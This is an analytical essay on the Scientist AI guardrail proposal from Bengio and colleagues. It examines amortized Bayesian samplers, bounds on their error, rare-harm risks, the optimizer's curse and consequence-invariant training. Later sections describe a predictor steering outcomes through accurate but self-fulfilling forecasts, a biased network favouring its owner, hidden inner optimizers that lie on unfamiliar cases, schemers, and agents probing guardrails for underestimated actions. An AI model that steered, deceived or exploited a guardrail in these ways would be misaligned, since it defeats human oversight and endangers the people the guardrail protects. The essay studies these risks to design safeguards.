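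As with the FCS test for GFlowNets, the result depends on which objects the auditor includes. The variance is 0.54 across all three theories but only 0.00008 across theories 1 and 2. Both research teams normally draw the theories from Q, which makes the calculation efficient but rarely tests theories to which Q gives too little probability. However, an auditor can calculate the ratio for any theory, including one that a critic suggests and Q has never produced, which samples from Q alone would not allow.

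Mishra and colleagues tested the self-consistency loss on a problem with ten unknown means and a prior centered on zero. A network trained only on simulations failed completely once the observed values were centered on 2 or more, and its posteriors showed almost no uncertainty. They then added the loss on 32 observations that were centered on 3 and stood in for real data, without giving the network the true means. Its posteriors became almost exact, even for observations well beyond 3. In some tests, four such observations were enough for a large improvement. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) extends the approach to real data that arrive after the original training.

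### Spending more computation on each answer

Engineers can also use the network's output as a starting point for optimization. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) describes semi-amortized inference, in which the network proposes a mean and variance for an input and an optimizer then adjusts them to raise the evidence lower bound for that input. In the example of the two rates, this could remove the amortization gap of 0.125 nats but not the approximation gap of 0.511 nats.

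Importance resampling can produce distributions outside that family. The system draws several theories from Q and keeps one with probability proportional to its weight. With 20 draws, the additive sampler would keep theory 3 about 18% of the time, compared with 5% with a single draw and 20% under the exact posterior. Shu and colleagues draw from every distribution the optimizer passes through, not only the last one. They prove that, with fresh draws and the best mixing proportions, the resampled distribution is at least as close to the exact posterior as the final optimized one, measured by KL(Q to P_n).

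Most datasets don't need this much work, so *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) uses slower methods only for the hard ones. The workflow accepts the network's answer unless the dataset is further from the training average than 95% of the training datasets. For datasets that fail this test, it reweights the network's draws with Pareto smoothed weights and accepts the result if k is at most 0.7. It runs MCMC on the remaining datasets, starting the chains from the network's draws.

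| Problem | Datasets | Network alone | With weights | MCMC | Unresolved | Total minutes | Minutes with MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

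The savings are large even though the totals include training the network. But the first check measures only how unusual the data are, and Li and colleagues found that some ordinary-looking datasets got poor answers. They suggest sending every dataset through the weighting step when accuracy is critical. That is clearly the better choice for a new additive, since computing the weights took at most about three seconds per accepted dataset in these experiments.

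*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) uses the network within a Markov chain. The network updates the unknowns that take a lot of computation to sample, given the current values of the others, and standard methods update the rest. The paper tests this on a model of mathematics scores with 21,757 unknowns, covering 10,820 schools in 54 countries. On the model's overall parameters, a classifier could barely distinguish the results from those of a standard sampler (50.8% correct, where guessing gives 50%). When the parameters for schools and countries were included, the classifier was correct 76.4% of the time.

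The standard sampler was also ten times faster on that problem, because its updates had simple formulas. On a model of bicycle hires, whose likelihood takes more computation, the semi-amortized method was more than three times as efficient as NUTS for the larger sets of stations.

Refinement and weighting don't search for theories that Q never proposes, and MCMC chains that start from Q's draws may never reach a distant mode. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this during training by adding a second sampler, trained on the reward that the first has failed to capture. If the first additive sampler has found only theories 1 and 2, it accounts for 0.24 of the total reward of 0.30, and the second has only theory 3's 0.06 left to learn. Drawing from the two samplers in the ratio 0.24 to 0.06 then gives theory 3 its correct probability of 0.20.

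In experiments on artificial problems with many modes, a single GFlowNet stopped improving once it had learned the easy modes, while the boosted versions kept improving. But the second sampler still has to find theory 3. If it doesn't, its estimate of the remaining reward will be close to zero, just as it would be if the first sampler had missed nothing.

### Noise and bias

More draws reduce the noise, or scatter, in a sampled report (its standard deviation between runs) but not the bias (the error in its average over many runs). The table shows both for the additive, where the exact answer is 0.285.

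| Method | Average, 20 draws | Scatter | Average, 1,000 draws | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.285 | 0.075 | 0.285 | 0.011 |
| Poorly trained sampler | 0.171 | 0.049 | 0.171 | 0.007 |
| Poorly trained sampler with importance weights | 0.267 | 0.12 | 0.284 | 0.018 |
| Sampler that never finds theory 3, with or without weights | 0.131 | 0.032 | 0.131 | 0.005 |

With 20 draws, the importance weights reduce bias but add noise, and the typical total error is about 0.12 with or without them. With 1,000 draws, the error falls to 0.018 with the weights but is still 0.114 without them. Extra draws therefore do little to reduce the error unless the developer also weights them.

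The Scientist AI reduces noise by averaging over the sets of statements that its Explainer proposes. Bengio and colleagues write that the Explainer is "not an independent source of truth", since all the probabilities come from the Predictor. If the Predictor gives theory 3 a probability of 0.05, averaging over more sets will bring the average closer to 0.05.

If the Predictor's probabilities fully obeyed the laws of probability, its average over explanations would equal its single-pass answer. Averaging can reduce bias only where the two differ and the intermediate judgments are better. They plausibly are, since "does this compound build up in the liver?" may be easier to judge than "is this additive safe?" The benefit comes from breaking the question into easier parts, not from drawing more samples. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring the error from limited computation to future work.

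Running a sampler for longer can even make the bias worse. Stevenson and colleagues analyze a chain that starts at the exact posterior and then uses learned updates. If D is the updates' total KL error per pass, averaged over the exact posterior, then after t passes

TV ≤ √(t × D / 2).

For D = 0.0001 nats, the bound is 0.07 after 100 passes, but it reaches 1 after 20,000 and guarantees nothing. They also prove that, however small D is, there are cases where the chain eventually settles on a distribution almost entirely different from the exact posterior, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the bound.

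This happens when the network is wrong only in a region that the exact posterior rarely visits, so its mistakes there add little to D. If the chain enters such a region once in 10,000 passes and the faulty updates let it leave only once in a million, it will spend 99% of its time there. Stevenson and colleagues saw nothing so extreme on real data, and longer training reduced the errors they did find. Other methods avoid the problem by accepting or rejecting each proposed update according to its prior, likelihood and probability under Q, which keeps the exact posterior as the chain's target.

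### When nobody can evaluate a likelihood

That acceptance rule, like importance weights and self-consistency ratios, requires calculating how probable the data would be if a theory were true. This is possible for a well-described rat trial, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a toxicologist would write a particular email if theory 3 were true. Most of the evidence available to a general question-answering system is like that email.

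The network could estimate the likelihood itself, but Mishra and colleagues show that self-consistency then no longer identifies the exact posterior. Suppose the network assigns the trial result a probability of 0.30 under each of the three theories and returns the prior as its posterior. The ratio is 0.30 for every theory, so the check passes, and the network reports a 0.157 chance of harm. Ordinary calibration tests miss the same failure. Mishra and colleagues say the check must be combined with a loss that trains the likelihood on data, and in their experiments this combination still made the networks considerably more robust.

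The same problem affects audits that only compare the Scientist AI's answers with one another. A Predictor that wrongly treats the rat trial as irrelevant can still give perfectly consistent answers, so the audit alone wouldn't reveal the error. A well-designed training objective should penalize it, because a flat likelihood explains the data poorly.

A simulator can sometimes replace the likelihood. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) refines the network's posterior for one observation by proposing parameter values, simulating data from each, and favoring those whose simulated data have a summary close to that of the real data. This can correct the posterior but can't recover anything the summary left out, so a second version retrains the summary on simulations that resemble the observation. For questions in ordinary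 language, the simulator would have to generate both the state of the world and the documents people write about it. If the simulator is a language model, a test that uses it measures agreement with that model's assumptions.

Developers can also wait and compare reports with what happens. Calibration alone would again not favor any system over one that always states the base rate. A score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome can distinguish them. In the simulated additive trials, exact inference would beat the constant answer of 0.157 by an average of 0.024 nats per question. Such scores can rank two systems, but they don't show how far the better one is from the exact posterior, because nobody knows what score the exact posterior would get. For rare catastrophes, there would also be too few outcomes to compare.

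The remaining option is to test the system on questions where someone can calculate the likelihood, and assume that it is as accurate on questions where no one can. This assumption is risky even within statistics. Ko and Domke's network became unreliable on datasets much larger than those it was trained on.

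## What a bound on the gap implies for a single answer

Suppose an auditor uses the tests to show that the learned distribution lies within a certain distance of the exact posterior. People who might eat the additive need to know how wrong a single number, the reported 0.171, could be.

### From a distance to an error

Total variation distance is the easiest measure to convert, because it directly limits the error in the probability of any event A:

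|Q(A) − P_n(A)| ≤ TV.

The limit is slightly tighter if the report averages the chance of harm over theories. Correcting Q means moving a fraction TV of the probability from theories that have too much to theories that have too little. This changes the average by at most TV times the difference between the highest and lowest chances of harm. For the poorly trained additive sampler, the error can be at most 0.15 × (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.134, and the actual error is 0.114.

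The limit is looser for conditional questions, such as how likely harm would be if the additive turned out to bind to a liver protein. When a system answers by conditioning its learned distribution, the error can be as large as TV divided by the exact probability of the condition. If TV is 0.01 and the condition has probability 0.02, the answer could be off by 0.5.

GFlowNet losses sometimes give a bound on TV, but variational training minimizes a KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality converts one into the other:

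TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

Pinsker's inequality holds for both directions of the KL divergence. For the additive sampler, a divergence of 0.094 nats implies a total variation distance of at most 0.217, compared with the true value of 0.15.

Because Pinsker's inequality bounds the error by a square root, guaranteeing a small error requires a much smaller divergence. To keep every answer's error within 0.001, the divergence must be at most 2 × 0.001², or 0.000002 nats. A tighter inequality would not help much, because changing a probability from 0.500 to 0.501 produces a divergence of only 0.000002 nats. Young reported 0.000028 nats for an improved network, which guarantees answers only to within about 0.004. The encoders that Cremer and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had gaps of nearly 3 nats, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing above 2 nats.

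### Rare harms

A TV of 0.01 is small relative to a risk of 0.285, but if the exact risk is 0.005, a system with the same TV can report zero. Among a million buyers, that would leave 5,000 expected injuries unreported. If a guardrail allows 100 separate actions that each carry an unreported risk of 0.005, the chance of at least one harm is 39%.

For rare events, we need a measure that is sensitive to the ratio between two probabilities. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) explains that bounds based on KL divergence suit ordinary probabilities, and develops bounds for rare events from Rényi divergences. This family includes the KL divergence, and its higher orders penalize large ratios more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 from P_n to Q is

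log Σ P_n(h)² / Q(h).

For the additive sampler the sum is 1.474, so the divergence is 0.388 nats. If an event has probability q under Q, its exact probability is then at most √(1.474q).

Suppose the same sampler puts the chance of kidney failure at one in a million. The table shows how high the exact risk could be if an auditor knew only one fact about the gap.

| Known fact about the gap | Value | Highest possible exact risk |
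|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| KL(P_n to Q) | 0.140 nats | 0.016 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.388 nats | 0.0012 |
| Largest ratio of P_n to Q for any theory | 4 | 0.000004 |

All four rows describe the same sampler, but only the last gives a limit close to the reported risk. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) shows that such limits work only when the divergence is smaller than the negative logarithm of the reported probability, here 13.8 nats. Otherwise, the auditor cannot rule out that the harm is certain.

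Unfortunately, the most useful measures are also the hardest to check, because we can't find the largest ratio from the sampler's draws if they miss a theory.

### Average error and the question at hand

These limits apply to one input, such as the result of one rat trial, but training losses are averages over many inputs. An average error of 0.001 across 1,000 additives could mean an error of 0.001 on each, or an error of 0.5 on two of them and none on the rest.

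An average limits how common large errors can be. If the KL divergence averages 0.001 nats, at most 1% of inputs can have a divergence of 0.1 nats or more. But the average doesn't identify those inputs, so someone asking about a new additive can't tell whether their question is one of them.

The average also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the network makes an error of 0.5 on additives that build up in the liver and is exact on all others. The average error is 0.0005 if such additives make up one in 1,000 test cases, but 0.05 if they make up a tenth of what companies submit.

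### Rare confident mistakes

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the most dangerous errors become rare with enough training. These errors are the failures of epistemic caution described earlier for a tolerance of 0.2. For any tolerance ρ, an answer fails if it is below ρ/2 when the exact probability P_n is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when P_n is below 1 − ρ. At a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a network fails if it states a risk below 0.05 when P_n exceeds 0.10. A network is cautious at a given tolerance if the share of questions it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

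Testing at a single level misses many understated risks. At level 0.1, a report of zero passes when the exact risk is 0.08, and a report of 0.06 passes when the exact risk is 0.90. The full definition therefore requires caution at every level. Even then, a report that understates the risk fails only if the exact risk is more than twice the reported one. The poorly trained sampler's report of 0.171 passes at every level because the exact risk, 0.285, is less than twice 0.171. The report of 0.129 from the altered rewards fails at levels such as 0.27.

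According to Proposition 4.14 in the paper, the trained Predictor will be cautious in this sense. A failure at level ρ requires an error of more than ρ/2. Under Assumption 4.13, there is an error limit that shrinks to zero during training, as does the share of questions whose error exceeds it. Once the limit drops below ρ/2 (0.05 for ρ = 0.1), failures can occur only on those questions.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the Predictor converges to P_n, which Bengio and colleagues don't prove. Their requirement that only P_n minimizes the training objective makes convergence possible, but training can stall before it reaches the minimum. The hardness results for Bayesian inference don't contradict the assumption, because it allows unlimited training and exceptions. The assumption also gives no rate of convergence, so a developer can't use it to determine whether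 a particular network has trained for long enough.

The exceptions are rare only among the questions people ask once the system is in use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any network with finite training may be overconfident on some questions. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that failed when experiments reached conditions nobody had tested.

### Adding a margin

If a developer can bound the error, the guardrail can allow for it using Claim 4.18 in the same paper. Suppose the stated probability is within δ of the exact one, except in a small share β of cases. Then, outside those exceptions, if the stated probability is between l + δ and h − δ, the exact probability is between l and h.

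Suppose the guardrail that blocks additives with a risk above 0.20 has a margin of 0.12, slightly more than the sampler's actual error. It then allows only additives with a stated risk below 0.08, so it now blocks the one with a stated risk of 0.171.

The guardrail with the margin also blocks everything else with a stated risk above 0.08, including additives whose reports are exact. If a rat trial shows normal liver enzymes, the exact risk is 0.102, so the margin blocks a sale that the original guardrail would allow. A second normal trial would lower the exact risk to 0.066 and clear the additive. In this example, the added safety requires one more rat trial, which seems worthwhile.

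The trade-off is much worse for rare harms. With a margin of 0.12, a guardrail meant to block risks above 0.001 would block everything, even an additive with a stated risk of zero. To allow anything, it needs a margin below 0.001, and guaranteeing that through Pinsker's inequality requires a gap below the 0.000002 nats calculated earlier.

The 2026 guardrail uses log-odds, so even small absolute errors in its risk estimates can matter. Suppose the exact risk is 0.005 if the system releases an answer and 0.001 if it withholds it. Releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about five. If the Predictor estimates both risks at 0.003, each estimate is off by only 0.002, but the calculated increase is zero. A margin for this guardrail has to cover errors in the odds ratio, which a TV bound does little to limit.

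We could choose 0.12 only because we knew the exact answer. In his earlier blog post, Bengio suggests developers could measure training errors and use them to build confidence intervals. This should work when the network has found the right theories and given them slightly wrong probabilities, but not when it has missed one. Implausible theories that the network gives too much probability are less of a concern, since they can cause false alarms but don't hide the correct theory. To limit missing theories, Bengio proposes making the AI consider every theory in the scientific literature, so it could miss only theories that people had missed too.

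The 2026 paper recommends withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. That is sensible if doing nothing is safe. But if the new additive were replacing a more toxic one, blocking it could injure more people than it protected.

### Heeding the most worrying plausible theory

A guardrail can also err on the side of caution when the true theory is unknown. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the risk could give too low a figure if most members wrongly expect no harm, but acting on the highest estimate can't underestimate the risk. Since real theories differ in plausibility, Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is plausible and also predicts a high risk of harm.

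The simplest rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. After enough independent observations from the same source, this theory predicts at least as high a chance of harm as the true one. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts a higher chance of harm. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

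Observations are not independent when an agent's own choices affect what it sees. For this case, the paper proves that with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a chance of failure, not a margin), the true theory's posterior probability never drops below δ times its prior. Theory 3 has a prior of 0.10, so if it is true, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior will ever drop below 0.005.

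The guardrail can therefore keep a set of candidate theories and act on the one that gives the highest chance of harm. A theory stays in the set if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at all times. When it does, the highest chance of harm in the set is an upper limit on the true risk. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than closeness to P_n because it concerns what will actually happen.

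The table applies these rules to the additive, whose true risk is 0.90.

| Rule | With the exact posterior | With the poorly trained sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.285 | 0.171 |
| Highest product of probability and harm | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Worst candidate, α = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Worst candidate, α = 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Every cautious rule would block the sale at a threshold of 0.20, even with the poor sampler. But two of them give a figure of 0.30, which is far too low to be an upper limit on the true risk. A small α fixes this, provided the sampler gives theory 3 a reasonable probability. If the sampler gives it a probability of one in a million, theory 3 drops out of the set even at α = 0.004.

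Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions. Each action had ten random yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. There were only 1,024 possible lists, so they could compute the posterior exactly. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the highest-reward actions were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, with guardrails that blocked any action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold.

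Even a guardrail that knew the hidden list often let the agent die when the threshold was 0.1. A risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% chance of death. Averaging over the posterior prevented all deaths at strict thresholds but allowed many at looser ones.

The candidate rule blocked nearly every action when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the rule blocked few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the rule did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would need α below 0.00005, which is at the extremely cautious end of the range.

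When α was large, the estimates were usually higher than the true risks overall, but for actions with a true risk of 0.5 they were usually too low. The overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions, so the overall rate made the estimates look more cautious than they were for the decisions that mattered most.

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes these as toy settings where exact calculation is possible. For anything larger, the 2024 paper describes amortized inference as the expected way to estimate the posterior and search for cautious theories. It says that approximating the candidate set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and it does not settle how to correct for a network's errors. In the forum post about *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agrees with the likely objection that getting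 such an oracle is the hard part.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose the company has 100 candidate additives, each with an exact risk of 0.285, and plans to sell the one with the lowest reported risk. The reports are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05.

The lowest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the report for the chosen additive will give a risk of roughly 0.16, which is about 0.125 too low. A guardrail set at 0.20 would allow any particular additive less than 5% of the time, but it would have a 99% chance of allowing at least one of the hundred.

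Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased and their errors have a standard deviation of one, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the general result for costs. If people choose the decision with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate will on average be no higher than the true cost, and typically lower.

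The effect is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed this pattern. If the exact risks of the 100 additives also followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the report on the chosen one would understate its risk by about 0.089 instead of 0.125.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment to the estimates. In the example with varying risks, moving each report halfway toward the group average would remove the bias, but the company would need to know how large the errors are to do this. Exact posterior probabilities wouldn't need the adjustment because, for additives drawn from the prior, harm would occur at the stated rate even among those with the lowest reports. The optimizer's curse comes from the errors added by the learned sampler and the limited number of draws.

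Testing on fresh data doesn't always reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on data from randomized treatments, and the analysts use separate data to choose a treatment and to evaluate it. The treatment that looks best still has no benefit. The model fits well on average across the range of treatments, but choosing the one that looks best selects from the part of the range where the model fits badly.

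Selection also weakens the margin rule. In the example with equal risks, fewer than 1% of the reports understate the risk by more than 0.12. But in a batch of 100, there is a 56% chance that at least one does, and the company is looking for the lowest reported risk. A limit that held for every answer would still hold for the one this search finds. An agent that searches for actions a guardrail will approve weakens the rule in the same way, because the more actions it tries, the more likely it is to find one whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

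## Whether the errors are innocent or serve a purpose

An agent can exploit a guardrail's random errors. The errors might also favor one outcome, and measuring the guardrail's distance from the exact posterior would not show whether they do.

Suppose the exact posterior gives a risk of 0.25 for each of 1,000 additives, half made by the company and half by its competitors. Two networks are each off by 0.10 on every additive, so they always report either 0.15 or 0.35. The erratic network errs up or down at random, while the partial network reports 0.15 for the company's additives and 0.35 for its competitors'. Both networks' errors average about zero over the whole set. A guardrail that blocks additives with a risk above 0.20 should block all 1,000. With the erratic network it allows about 250 of the company's additives, and with the partial network it allows all 500.

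On one view, honesty depends on this pattern as well as on the size of the errors. By this standard, which we can call the disinterest standard, a report is honest if its error would have been the same whatever effects the report was going to have. The pattern alone doesn't show whether the reports meet the standard, because the company's additives might share a chemistry that the partial network happens to underrate. We would need to know whether its reports would change if a competitor owned the same additives.

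Bengio and colleagues call their Predictor "disinterested" in this sense. They concede that intention is hard to establish, but argue that it leaves a statistical trace, because a system with an aim reliably produces an outcome that aimless behavior would almost never produce. In their safety case, they try to show that training is very unlikely to produce such a system.

### Training without regard to consequences

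LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, compares the ideal to the laws of physics. *The Scientist AI* says that gravity pulls an apple down in the same way regardless of the moral character of the person asleep underneath.

Bengio and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule for training, which they call consequence-invariance. The objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must not reward or select a network for the effects that releasing its answers would have. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also excludes less obvious feedback, such as a company keeping whichever version led to the most sales or choosing between versions by their errors after release.

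The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences. Training can include the question of how many people would fall ill if the system released the figure 0.171, but the penalty for a wrong answer depends on its distance from the exact posterior, not on how many people fall ill. The design treats the released figure as set from outside, and no training signal passes back through it. If somebody later records what happened, a future training run can include the record as an ordinary observation.

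Some forecasts cause what they predict. If a forecast of a bank run makes depositors withdraw their money, a high forecast and a low one may both turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the code around the Predictor, whose audited rules might select the safer forecast.

### Relabelling the future

The formal version of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. For example, σ might swap heads and tails on tomorrow's coin toss, along with everything that follows from each. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

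Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A network with this symmetry gives the same probability to a question and to the relabelled question. The exact posterior has the symmetry, but so does a network that gives the same answer to everything, so the symmetry doesn't imply accuracy. A newly initialized network will almost certainly lack the symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues impose it on training instead. The objective must score a network and its relabelled version equally, and a training step between two networks must be as probable as the step between their relabelled versions.

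They illustrate the idea with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. The chance that it moves right equals whatever probability the predictor announces, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4, so any announcement between those limits is accurate. A predictor that secretly aimed to move the marker to +10 could announce 3/4 when the marker was below 10 and 1/4 when it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the marker would end up near +10.

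Swapping left and right everywhere, including in the announcements, changes no prior probability. Consequence-invariance therefore requires

Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z).

A predictor that announces 3/4 at +5 must announce 1/4 at −5. The steering predictor announces 3/4 at both, so it fails.

The symmetry doesn't rule out all steering. A predictor that always pushes the marker back toward zero satisfies the symmetry, because zero is its own mirror image. A predictor that pushes toward +10 from the right of zero and toward −10 from the left also satisfies it. The marker will then reach one of the two ends, although the predictor can't determine which. The result also assumes a prior that treats all possible announcements evenly. More generally, Bengio and colleagues note that the protection grows with the number of symmetries that move a target to a distinct counterpart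 that the questions can describe. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it. In a second example, the marker moves around a circle and a random offset after release makes every position equally likely, so an invariant predictor can't drive it toward any particular one.

The formal symmetry does not obviously apply to the question of whether the additive damages the liver. It would require a relabelling that swaps sick buyers with healthy ones but leaves the prior and everything known about livers unchanged, and it is hard to see how one could. For a question like this, most of the protection would have to come from the plain rule about training signals. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between that rule and the formal symmetry to future work.

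### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards steering might still produce a dangerous network by accident. Theorem 5.26 in the same paper limits the chance of this.

In the theorem, the designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The probability of H in each case comes from the exact posterior. For instance, if the probability of H rises from 0.001 to 0.005, the log-odds rise by 1.61, so the predictor is dangerous if the limit is 1.

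Now sort all possible networks into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training, when chance alone sets the weights. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction, in any band and at any step. Then, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands proves that the overall chance of a dangerous network is at most C_bad × R_shell. If one network in a billion is dangerous before training and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. But if training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, so it doesn't limit the risk.

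The theorem is therefore only as strong as the case for both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to let through 100 dangerous turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They use this figure to illustrate scale and don't assume independence. Bengio (2025) had already argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The case for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about consequences, so it could favor the dangerous networks only through accidental correlations with things it responds to, such as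 the size of the gradients.

The argument doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The additive is an example. If H were liver damage among the buyers, the inequality would still hold, but a single low estimate from the network would be enough to let the sale through and cause that damage, so there would be no reason to expect R_shell to be small.

Safety also requires that the guardrail work when it uses the exact posterior. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of H by less than 0.1. A hundred answers that each raise them by 0.05 would all pass, and if the increases add up, the odds of H would be about 148 times higher. Bengio and colleagues treat protection against this accumulation as a separate condition for designers to check.

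### One bias can produce many errors

A network's errors are not independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. If one network in 1,000 had a single bias that made it miss slow psychological harm, that network might make all 10,000 chatbot errors. The fraction of dangerous networks would then be about 10^−3 instead of 10^−20,000, even if no network had an aim.

Existing language models give some reason to expect shared errors. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred one hidden belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, this belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the remaining answers. The study measured consistency, not error, but if one belief drives that many answers, a mistake in it should affect them all. Wu and colleagues showed this on a small scale in their reaction-time experiment, where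 false data in one condition distorted the network's estimate for another.

The chance that random errors concentrate on the questions that matter for H depends on how many independent directions the errors can take. In the simplest version of the paper's geometry, a network's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for H. On average those 10,000 account for 1% of the squared error, and the chance that they account for 2% or more is below 10^−849. If shared weights left only 100 independent directions, one of which mattered for H, the average would still be 1%, but the chance of reaching 2% would be about 0.16.

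Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie along directions in which networks vary easily with little increase in loss. Their main reply is that a broad bias would raise the loss significantly, because it would clash with paraphrases and logical consequences of the same statements, and because the design requires training to give safety questions substantial weight.

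For rare harms, however, the penalty may be small. Under a logarithmic loss, stating a risk of 0.001 when the exact figure is 0.005 adds about 0.004 nats to the expected loss on that question. If safety questions made up 5% of training, making that error on every one would raise the average training loss by only 0.0002 nats.

### Dropped theories and low estimates

Some training methods drop minor modes of the posterior, which could lower risk estimates even if nothing in the network aims to lower them. Suppose the exact risk is 0.20, and a network drops theories that hold 10% of the probability and rescales the rest. The estimate rises to 0.222 if the lost theories predicted no harm, and falls to 0.111 if they predicted certain harm. The largest possible fall is therefore four times the largest possible rise, and the ratio can be larger for rarer harms. At an exact risk of 0.01, losing 1%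 of the probability can raise the estimate only to 0.0101 but can lower it to zero.

The average effect depends on which theories the network drops. An unprecedented catastrophe has never appeared in the data, so the theories that predict it will often be improbable. A network that tends to drop improbable theories would then understate many such risks at once. If the dropped theories were instead no more alarming than the rest, overestimates and underestimates of risk would cancel on average.

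This matters for C_bad as well as R_shell. Where dropping a minor theory barely raises the loss, training may leave many networks with that defect, although nothing in the objective refers to consequences. A developer can reduce the problem by training with KL(P_n to Q) instead. The 2026 paper specifies what the objective must achieve but not which objective to use, so it is unclear how far its Predictor would have this defect.

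Under the theorem's definition, a network that understates enough risks is dangerous whatever the cause. It is still honest by the disinterest standard, because it would make the same errors no matter who gained from them. A network can therefore be both honest and dangerous, so the argument that purposeful deception is rare doesn't cover every network that would count as dangerous.

### Could a hidden optimizer arise anyway?

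An inner optimizer is a search process that forms inside a network during training and pursues its own goal. Critics argue that training for accurate prediction may favor one, because a general planner can handle many more situations than a collection of rules of thumb. Such a planner might predict accurately throughout training and then lie about an unfamiliar case. Others reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. Engineers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations, which doesn't require the model to have goals about the future.

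Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous inner optimizer would have to either appear in the explanations, where auditors could find it, or keep up a coordinated pattern of false answers, which the theorem makes improbable. They don't claim that an inner optimizer is impossible. The Predictor also has no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder. But coordination doesn't always need memory. Every copy of a network has the same weights, so a fixed disposition to understate one kind of harm would produce the same falsehood in every copy.

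The rarity argument relies on counting, but other AI safety researchers have used counting to reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that many different goals would give a network a reason to behave well in training, so schemers might outnumber honest networks among the capable ones. Bengio and colleagues count patterns of answers, most of which accomplish nothing, while these researchers count goals that would lead to good answers in training. Neither count determines which networks training produces.

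Another objection is that a disinterested predictor might lose out commercially to AIs that can run experiments, because they will learn things that an AI with a fixed dataset can't. Bengio and colleagues answer that separate code can search databases and run simulations for the Predictor, as long as success means a better fit to the posterior. They accept that training the Predictor itself on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

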